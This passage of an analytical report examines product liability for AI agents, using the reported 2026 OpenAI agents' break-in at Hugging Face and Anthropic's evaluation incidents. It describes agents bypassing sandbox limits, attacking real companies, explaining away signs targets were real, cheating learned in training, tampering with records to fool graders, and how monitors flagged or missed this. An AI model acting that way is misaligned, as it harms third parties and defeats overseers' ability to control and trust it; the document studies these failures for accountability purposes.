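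The defence refers to whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it concerns whether the problem could be detected in a particular model. The general knowledge that agents sometimes skip required questions matters mainly because it helps the developer decide what to look for. Whether the developer could have prevented the problem doesn't matter for the defence, because a developer that finds a flaw it can't train away can still delay the launch, take away the agent's power to delete files, or set money aside for claims.

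Some failures are rare but easy to detect with enough tests. Suppose the agent skips the question at random in one deletion task out of 100,000. If the developer runs 10,000 tests, its chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. With 300,000 tests, the chance is about 95%, and if each automated test costs €0.10, the total is €30,000. A court shouldn't call such a defect undiscoverable, even if every other developer stops at 10,000 tests.

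A hidden trigger is much harder to find. Suppose the agent fails only when three particular words from a vocabulary of 20,000 appear in a folder's name. Testing all of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible combinations at 10 cents each would cost around €130 billion. Repeating the usual tests won't help if none of them contains those three words.

The defence has its best chance here if the court accepts the narrow description of the defect. The defence depends on what could be known, whatever the cost of finding out, but a search that nobody could ever complete is hardly a way to discover a defect. The developer would also have to prove that no cleverer, accessible method would have worked. For example, researchers might have been able to find the trigger by examining the model's internal values instead of trying every folder name.

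Under the English decision on infected blood, a producer that knows about a type of danger can't argue that the defect was undiscoverable, even if it can't identify the dangerous units. The comparison with AI agents isn't exact, since a blood service knows that some of its own bags carry a virus, while a developer knows only that agents like its own sometimes fail in this way. But both can warn their customers and buy insurance, so a court could easily treat them alike.

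Hindsight will make the defence even harder to prove. After the accident, the family's expert knows the folder's name and may be able to reproduce the failure in minutes. The court has to imagine somebody looking for the problem in January without that clue. If the evidence doesn't show whether that person could have found it, the developer has to pay.

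## Whether a court can tell that an agent followed its specification

Proof is also a problem for any rule that depends on whether an agent followed its specification. Somebody has to establish what the agent did, find the version of the specification that applied, and decide whether the conduct matched it. This is fairly easy in the photo case, because the deletion log and the date the family last opened the archive show whether the agent kept to the two-year rule. It's much harder when the specification requires the agent to minimise harm or to respect what the user really wants.

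### Testing models against a published specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests that expose problems in model specifications. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use and had AI models write requests that set two of these values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. They gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 of these requests. At least two models responded to over 220,000 of them in significantly different ways, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

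Models from different companies follow different documents, so their disagreements don't show that any of them broke its own rules. The researchers therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. Three AI graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Spec, each request and its answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous by majority vote.

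| 1,000 scenarios from each group | All five models complied | At least one model failed or was ambiguous | All five failed or were ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Scenarios on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often the models broke the Spec in ordinary use. For a court, it matters more how often the graders disagreed about the same answer. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, Gemini to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed 72% of the time on average, with a range of 68% to 77%.

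Graders who objected at random at these rates would still agree about 52% of the time. The actual graders agreed 72% of the time, which is (72 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52), or about 42%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues report this measure, called Fleiss' kappa, as 0.42.

The researchers attributed most of the disputed cases to different readings of the Spec, not to carelessness. For example, a model wrote a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change at a parent's request. o3 judged it compliant because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a breach because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both readings are defensible, so a better grader wouldn't settle the disagreement.

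The Spec sometimes contradicted itself. It required models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid giving dangerous help, so a model that received a risky but possibly legitimate research question could breach one principle by answering and the other by refusing. In other places the Spec had too little detail. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also gave useful safety advice and others gave none, but all of them complied with the Spec. Zhang and colleagues give examples of these problems but don't count them, so their study can't show how often the Spec contradicted itself or lacked detail.

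The study has other limits as evidence about agents. The models are old, and OpenAI has rewritten the Spec since. The graders judged conversations, and it is usually easier to tell whether an agent deleted a file without asking than whether an essay was objective. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, although two of the three graders came from other companies.

A court should also be cautious about OpenAI's own compliance tests, because OpenAI wrote the Spec and also chooses the scenarios and the graders. Even an average compliance rate of 98% would not show whether the agent complied on the day it deleted the family's photographs.

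### What an expert could tell the court

American federal judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it errs. An expert who used an AI grader could report how often it agreed with other graders, but nobody can calculate an error rate for questions that have no agreed right answer.

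Each side could also choose the graders whose verdicts favor it. Among the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority of graders found that all five models had failed in 9.7%. When the researchers counted an answer as a failure if any grader objected, the figure rose to 49.4%. An expert who picked among the verdicts after seeing them could therefore find about five times as many of these failures. A judge could prevent this by making both sides agree on the graders and their instructions before the grading starts.

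When a specification supports two readings, the court, rather than an expert, should probably choose between them. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A specification isn't a contract with the victim, but the developer chose the words and could have tested them for ambiguity before release. Without a similar rule for specifications, vague wording would protect the developer whenever the victim bears the burden of proof.

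### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-ins of 2026 raise these difficulties in a case with real victims. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym that July. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

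OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They bypassed both restrictions, shared discoveries and looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

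OpenAI admits several mistakes. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its customers and without its monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

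OpenAI classified the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so the break-in deviated at least from their instructions. But OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly cheated in elaborate ways during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. A lawyer for Hugging Face could argue that the agents behaved as OpenAI had trained them to.

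Even the scoring does not make clear whether the agents followed their specification. Most of them already had the correct hidden answer before they finished attacking Hugging Face. They continued because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in therefore violated their instructions without raising the score they were trying to improve.

### Anthropic's four incidents

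OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and the company disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. In each case, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

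| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software on a public site, from which 15 real systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
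| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

These four don't include a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access on purpose.

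Anthropic changed its classification of the incidents within six weeks. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds the model. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the incidents. TechSpot quoted the company as conceding that there had been a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned". By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm.

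The prompts and the attacks were the same throughout. If Anthropic had been sued in a jurisdiction that excuses developers whose agents followed their specifications, its July report would have supported its defence, but its September report would have undermined it.

### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (August 2025) recommends using these traces to establish why something went wrong, and gives the example of an OpenAI agent whose trace showed it planning to cheat on a test. A court would want to read the trace too, since it looks like a witness statement made at the time.

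Anthropic's reversal shows that a trace can be an unreliable record of what an agent believed. In July the company accepted that its models had believed they were in a simulation, because they had written that they were. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with different evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

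Reading the trace can also sway a grader. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning along with them, and about half when it read the actions alone. The reasoning had the opposite effect with the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An expert should therefore grade the conduct both with and without the trace and explain any difference.

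Reruns can also show a court how often an agent behaves a certain way, because the same agent can behave differently each time. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the run in which it stopped is weak evidence of a sound design. The family in the photo case could use reruns to find out how often their agent fails to ask.

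But usually only the developer can run such experiments, and it also holds the records. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the attack but, according to Fortune, limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May and the alert in June, which are among the most important facts for a negligence claim. Redwood Research also believed OpenAI had redacted important information, and the investigators' task did not include checking OpenAI's own report. Anthropic agreed to give METR wider access, including transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents.

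A company can also search its records in good faith and miss something. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that the search had overlooked and that Anthropic came across while collecting material for METR. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader.

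### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on the models' conduct. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to both words because people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it".

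Their own account begins with the staff and covers about nine weeks, from the sighting on 26 May to late July, when OpenAI was still shutting down the models involved. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal tool. It made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within days, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

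This is clearly the right place to start for a negligence claim, because a court needs to know who saw the alert in June and why they let the test continue, and it can't learn that from the agents' motives. But the disputed words don't always help the company. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes agents that "went rogue" while reporting on a lawsuit that blames OpenAI. Under American product law, a developer that admits its agent departed from the intended design has conceded most of a manufacturing-defect claim.

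The developer's choices also partly determine how a model behaves. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages are probably too high, because the simulation software was meant to provoke bad behaviour. But the models were tested in similar surroundings, and Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of the improvement. An inquiry that looked only at alerts and internet connections would miss the developer's training choices.

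What Nguyen and colleagues get right is that a description of the model can work as an excuse. In fact, two opposite descriptions can.

| The developer's description | How it could excuse the developer | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its design | It did the task it was given and nothing malfunctioned | The developer's own instructions led to the harm |
| The agent departed from its design | Nobody told it to do this or expected it to | The developer released or ran something that didn't work as intended |

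Anthropic wrote in its July report that attacking an external system was "in line with the task Claude had been given", which could support the first excuse. OpenAI's report refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", which could support the second. Neither company was making a legal argument, and Anthropic added that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

In an American lawsuit, a defendant may plead defences that contradict each other. A developer could argue that its agent followed its specification and, if the court disagreed, that nobody could have foreseen the deviation. California's AB 316 blocks only the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a court accepted both of the developer's arguments as valid defences, the victim could lose whether or not the court found that the agent had followed its specification.

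### The break-ins under the four rules

If Hugging Face and the companies that Claude broke into sued for their losses, they couldn't use the EU directive, because only individuals can invoke it. The four rules can still be applied to their cases as general principles.

To be fully excused, OpenAI would have to show that its agents followed their specification, and its own report makes that very difficult. Some agents wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. A court would also have to decide which version of the Model Spec applies. OpenAI revised it in August and October, after the attack, so neither revision should count. The judge would also need to know how far, if at all, OpenAI had trained an unreleased research model to follow the Spec.

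Anthropic would have a better chance if the court looked only at the prompts, which told the models to break into something and set no limits on where to look. The victims would reply that a prompt describing a simulation can't authorise attacks on real companies, and would quote Anthropic's own verdict of misalignment. It would be perverse if Anthropic benefited from the missing limits, because omitting them was one of the mistakes that made the attacks more likely.

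If liability depends on whether the design was unreasonable, the claimants have to identify a safer alternative, and the companies have published several. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could answer that the original test was meant to measure what a model can do without such restraints. That is a good reason to leave out safeguards that change the model's behaviour, but a poor one to leave out monitors, which can be used during a test without making the model any less capable.

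Different training might also have helped. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and tested eight of its ordinary models in it, none of which attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely, though the evidence comes from another company's model and a much easier attack.

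The easiest alternative for Anthropic was to check whether the machines could reach the internet. It could also have stated in the prompt which systems were off limits. Anthropic thought in July that this would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments support this for Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. They give less support for Mythos 5, which did severe harm in most runs of a simulation that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits. A claimant would therefore need evidence about the particular model that attacked it.

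OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, has objected that California is singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That objection would help only a little in a negligence case, because a common practice can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most of the industry had none.

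To use a development-risk defence, the companies would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the problem. OpenAI could point out that its agents used previously unknown software flaws. But the court could describe the danger more broadly, as agents in a test reaching the internet, and OpenAI's own staff had already seen that happen in May. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

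Anthropic could say that it had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. But it had described milder forms of the same behaviour when it released earlier models, and it doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. Anyone who checked could also have found the open internet connection.

Under a rule with no excuse, the claimants would mainly have to show that the agents caused their losses, and that a person who did the same would be liable. Even then, they would need to know whose agents they were. Lopez observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Anthropic's models affected three organisations in the first incidents, and Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so they could hardly have sued anyone if Anthropic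 hadn't told them.

### The lawsuits and inquiries so far

OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a bigger one in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also argues that its practices are a public nuisance, a doctrine that American states have used against opioid companies with mixed results. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

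Bonta doesn't need to prove that any agent followed or broke the Model Spec. He alleges that OpenAI's models ignore instructions, cheat and try to deceive their monitors, and he treats this as evidence against the company. For the deception claim, the court will have to compare OpenAI's public promises about safety with what it did. In such a case, a published document that a developer might have hoped to use in its defense can become evidence against it. Pusateri replied that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, and listed the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

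As of early November, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of states acting together, as well as separate ones by the attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, while OpenAI describes the main model as internal only. The difference could matter in court because product liability normally begins when a product reaches the market.

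In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays, Stanciuc reports. This came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Anthropic had warned in September that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs.

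## Which rule leads developers to do more alignment work

Supporters of liability expect it to prevent harm as well as address harm that has already happened. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want to hold the makers and users of advanced AI models liable, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. They may be right, but a company can also respond to liability by buying insurance, writing longer warnings or rewriting its specification. Whether it does more alignment research depends a lot on which excuses the law allows.

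### One research project under the four rules

Suppose an agent manages the electricity in people's homes, and its specification lets it switch off any device it judges nobody needs. In 100 homes a year, it follows this rule and causes a flood by switching off something important, such as a basement pump or the heater that stops a water pipe from freezing. Each flood causes €20,000 of damage, for a total of €2 million a year. The devices vary so much that no list of exceptions would help, and nobody would keep an agent that asked before switching off each device.

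A €600,000 research project would give the agent a better way to work out what its owners care about. It would cut the floods to 40 a year and save €1.2 million in the first year alone, so it is worth doing. But nobody has done it yet, and no existing test can identify which devices the agent will misjudge.

| Rule | Developer's cost without the research | Developer's cost with the research | Does the research pay? |
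|---|---|---|---|
| Full excuse | €0 | €0.6m | No |
| Unreasonable design, if courts consider only designs already available | €0 | €0.6m | No |
| Unreasonable design, if courts ask whether the developer should have done the research | €1.2m to €2m | €0.6m | Yes |
| Development-risk defence, while nobody could have discovered the defect | €0 | €1.4m | No |
| No excuse | €2m | €1.4m | Yes |

Under the design rule, the developer's liability depends on whether a court considers it unreasonable to have skipped the research. If it does, the developer owes at least €1.2 million for the 60 floods the research would have prevented. It may owe the full €2 million, because nobody can tell which 60 those were. Each of the 100 families can show a 60% chance that the research would have kept its basement dry, and civil courts usually require only that a claim is more likely true than not.

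The development-risk defence gives the worst incentive in this example. If the developer does the research, it learns about the danger and can't use the defence for the 40 floods that remain. It then pays €800,000 for those floods on top of the €600,000 research cost, whereas staying ignorant would have cost it nothing. The developer does better to wait for a university to publish the method. Once the method is published, doing nothing costs €2 million a year, but if adopting the method costs €100,000, the developer pays only €900,000 in total.

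This result holds only if a court accepts that the defect was undiscoverable. If the court described the danger broadly, as agents switching off things people need, it would reject the defence, and the developer would face the same costs as under the rule with no excuse. So the bad incentive is probably rare in Europe, but it arises when a failure is new and existing methods can't find it, which is when research would be most useful.

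If the developer is not excused, it does alignment research whenever the research costs less than the €1.2 million it saves. But a developer with only €500,000 to lose won't spend €600,000 on that research to avoid a bill it could never pay.

### The theory of learning about a risk

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this kind of choice in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his result: strict liability gives a company the right incentive to find out how dangerous its activity is, while negligence does so only in some versions, depending on whether courts judge just the company's precautions or also its decision to stay uninformed.

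A negligence rule can even lead developers to do too much research. Louis Kaplow and Shavell pointed out in another 1992 article that a company that learns what reasonable care requires, and then takes that care, escapes liability even for accidents it can't prevent. If the home-energy developer would otherwise owe €2 million, it would spend up to that much on research that prevents only €1.2 million of damage.

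Developers seem more likely to do too little research than too much, because victims will struggle to prove that a developer should have done more. Shavell (2024) gives the example of a company that keeps an old crane because it knows a clear need for a new one would be hard to prove. An expert can test a new crane, but a flooded family's expert would have to tell the court what the developer would have found in an experiment nobody ran. Most courts will probably consider only designs that already exist, and then the developer has no reason to do the research.

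A court could avoid this by judging an old design with later knowledge, as the *Barker* decision allowed in California. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines how this practice affects manufacturers, with the asbestos cases as a prominent example. In the home-energy example, the effect depends on how likely someone else is to find the problem. If the developer sees a 50% chance that a university will publish the method and a court will then apply it to past floods, its expected bill is €1 million a year, which is more than the research costs. At 10%, the expected bill is €200,000, which is less than the research costs. Hindsight therefore gives developers the least incentive to research problems that nobody else is studying.

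Even full liability can leave worthwhile research unfunded, because some of the savings go to competitors. Suppose five developers sell similar agents, each developer's agents cause €2 million of flood damage a year, and research to reduce the damage costs €2 million. If all five adopt the resulting method, it saves €6 million a year in total. But the developer that paid for the research saves only €1.2 million a year, so none of them would fund it alone if they counted only one year's savings. The five could share the cost, or a government could pay.

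The other gap is that many victims never sue. Haykel recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to stop it. Hardly anyone sues over such a small sum. In the home-energy example, the research pays for itself in the first year only if more than half the families claim, since half of €1.2 million is €600,000. More families would claim for a flooded house than for lost photographs, so full liability probably encourages more work on preventing floods.

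### Developers who can't pay

Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its full liability "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. In one of the paper's examples, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

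The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the home-energy developer has €1 million. Under strict liability, it goes bankrupt even if it does the research, because the research costs €600,000 and the remaining floods cost €800,000, a total of €1.4 million. Under negligence, if the research counts as reasonable care, the developer pays only the €600,000 and survives. So strict liability leads to the research only if the developer has more than €1.4 million, while under the more demanding version of the design rule it needs only a little over €600,000.

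In Shavell's model, care is effort, which doesn't use up the company's money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. This may be because a company close to bankruptcy pays for care with money that would otherwise have gone to victims. MacMinn's finding makes it harder to say which rule is generally better for small developers.

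The largest AI developers could easily pay for 100 floods, but they too are judgment proof when the harm is large enough. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance if an AI system that controls critical infrastructure fails.

A common answer is to require insurance or a minimum level of assets, and Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that have little money but ought to operate. For example, a start-up with a safer agent might be unable to afford the cover. Insurance also improves incentives only when the insurer can see how careful the company is. The developer will do the home-energy research if the insurer can check it and cut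 the annual premium from €2 million to €800,000, but has no such incentive if the insurer can't check and the premium stays the same.

Compulsory insurance is likely to encourage visible safeguards and standard tests more than new research, because research is harder for insurers to check. An insurer can easily check that an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes a file, but not whether a research team has understood why a model misjudges its users.

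### What insurers do about AI

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. An exclusion doesn't reward alignment research, but it leaves more of the loss with the developer, which gives developers who can pay a reason to do the research.

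*When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) interviews a lawyer at Reed Smith about gaps in existing insurance policies, including cover for suppliers' outages and for models that fail over time. A model that gradually worsens is awkward to insure because a policy usually covers events in a particular period, and it may be unclear when the failure began.

Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a model performs worse than it did at first, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This is close to insurance against deviation. Such a policy might pay nothing for an agent that had always flooded 100 homes a year, because its performance would not have worsened. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, tests agents against its own safety standard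 before it insures them, which is closer to what Shavell's theory requires.

The sums insured are still small compared with the worst risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, although its sources disagreed about the amount. That would pay for 15,000 floods at $20,000 each, but less than 1% of a $100 billion disaster.

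### Whether developers would do the work anyway

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that product liability is worth what it costs. Customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set safety standards, so companies already have reasons to be careful. Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that for every dollar a victim receives, the two sides spend about a dollar on legal and administrative costs. Hylton (2013) summarises them as finding the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products.

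Their objection matters in the home-energy example. Without liability, the developer skips the research and the floods cost €2 million a year. With full liability, the first year costs €2.2 million: €600,000 for research, €800,000 for the remaining floods and €800,000 for lawyers and administration. Society is therefore worse off that year, even though the research gets done. From the second year, with the research complete, the total falls to €1.6 million a year. Full liability becomes cheaper overall after a year and a half if the research stays useful that long, which is far from certain if the developer replaces its models often.

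The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They have long argued that tort law lets people hold whoever wronged them to account. A calculation like this one leaves that out, along with the relief of a family that gets its €20,000.

The argument from reputation works best when customers know how safe a product is. Few buyers of a new AI agent do, and people who never bought it can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. In *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), Polinsky and Shavell accept the second point and would make companies pay only for harm to third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could recover damages from OpenAI, but the family that lost its photographs could not recover any from the developer that sold it the file agent.

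Developers do some alignment work even when no court has ruled against them. For example, Anthropic suspects that changes to its training made its newer models less harmful in a simulated break-in. But fear of future lawsuits may have been one reason for that work, along with reputation and pressure from governments, and nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that more safety isn't always better. If preventing the remaining 40 floods would cost €3 million a year and compensating the families would cost €800,000, the developer should compensate them. Full liability also leads the developer to that decision.

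### Evidence from factories and medical implants

Nobody has measured how liability affects alignment research, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

In 1993 W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a study comparing American manufacturers' research spending with the liability costs in their industries. Average liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. Low and moderate liability costs increased research spending, but very high ones reduced it. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were trying to avoid claims over bad designs.

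This supports the economists' prediction only loosely. Industries with high liability costs differ in other ways that could affect research, and the study counted all product research, not just safety research. The manufacturers also faced fairly predictable liability costs. An AI developer worried about a single enormous claim may be more like the companies with the highest liability costs, which did less research.

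Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo had a better way to isolate the effect of liability. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears, and several big suppliers stopped selling materials to the makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Patenting on implants fell by about 36% relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting on these materials did not change significantly.

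An AI company that supplies a model for other firms' agents is a little like DuPont. If it must pay for all the harm those agents cause, it may stop serving the riskiest customers, and their research may suffer more than its own. But DuPont could leave the implant market with little effect on its business, while selling access to models is a large part of an AI developer's business. Patents also measure invention rather than safety, and some of the missing inventions might have been dangerous.

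By contrast, an earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that American states produced fewer medical device patents after they limited doctors' liability for malpractice, mainly in fields where patients sue most often. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make treatment safer. Similarly, a bank that is liable for its agents may pay for better monitoring and more reliable models, even if the developer is not liable. I think this is the most encouraging of the three results for alignment, though medical devices are much easier to buy off the shelf than an aligned model.

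### How developers might avoid liability instead

Under a full excuse, rewriting the specification is often cheaper than research. Suppose the specification requires a home-energy agent to ask before it switches off a pump, but the agent fails to ask 50 times a year, and the resulting floods cost €1 million. Better training might cost €600,000. Deleting the requirement costs nothing, and the agent's behaviour in all of those floods would then conform to the specification. Defenders of the excuse can reply that customers and journalists might notice the change, though they probably wouldn't if the requirement were replaced with an instruction to "use good judgement". Rewriting the specification doesn't protect the developer under the other rules, because a court can find the agent's design unreasonable or the agent defective whatever the specification says.

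The development-risk defence may discourage developers from publishing safety research, because a published paper makes a danger discoverable for everyone. If five developers each cause €2 million of flooding a year and nobody can yet explain it, the defence saves them €10 million in total. But a developer that has fixed the problem gains by publishing, because its competitors lose their defence. Withholding the research wouldn't preserve its own defence anyway. The temptation to withhold research is strongest for a developer that has found a problem it can't fix.

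Under every rule that requires proof, a developer that publishes its findings risks having them used against it in court. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights in which lawyers can draw on a "historic paper trail" from AI companies. A developer may therefore investigate less or write less down. But a company that never investigated will find it harder to convince a jury that it was careful, and courts can order developers to hand over unpublished results.

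Under the revised EU directive, a developer might also give up the power to update its agent, so that research published after launch can't count against it. This would be expensive, because the developer could no longer fix bugs or add features. The Cyber Resilience Act will also limit this option from December 2027, when it will require manufacturers to deal with security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years.

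A developer may also keep the power to update the agent but hesitate to use it. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) studies a similar problem with recalls. If only 20 of the 100 flooded families suspect the agent, an update that openly fixes the fault could alert the other 80, who are together owed €1.6 million. But delay causes more floods, at €20,000 each, and a court may punish a company that knew of the danger and kept quiet.

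Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could reduce open-source AI development. A company that gives its model away can't raise its price to cover claims. The EU's development-risk defence may instead encourage open release, because a developer that can't update downloaded weights is judged by what people knew at launch. Legislators could protect open release by making the firm that builds a commercial agent on the weights pay for harm, since that firm has customers and can add safeguards. But the original developer, which is best placed to improve the model's training, would then have less reason to do so.

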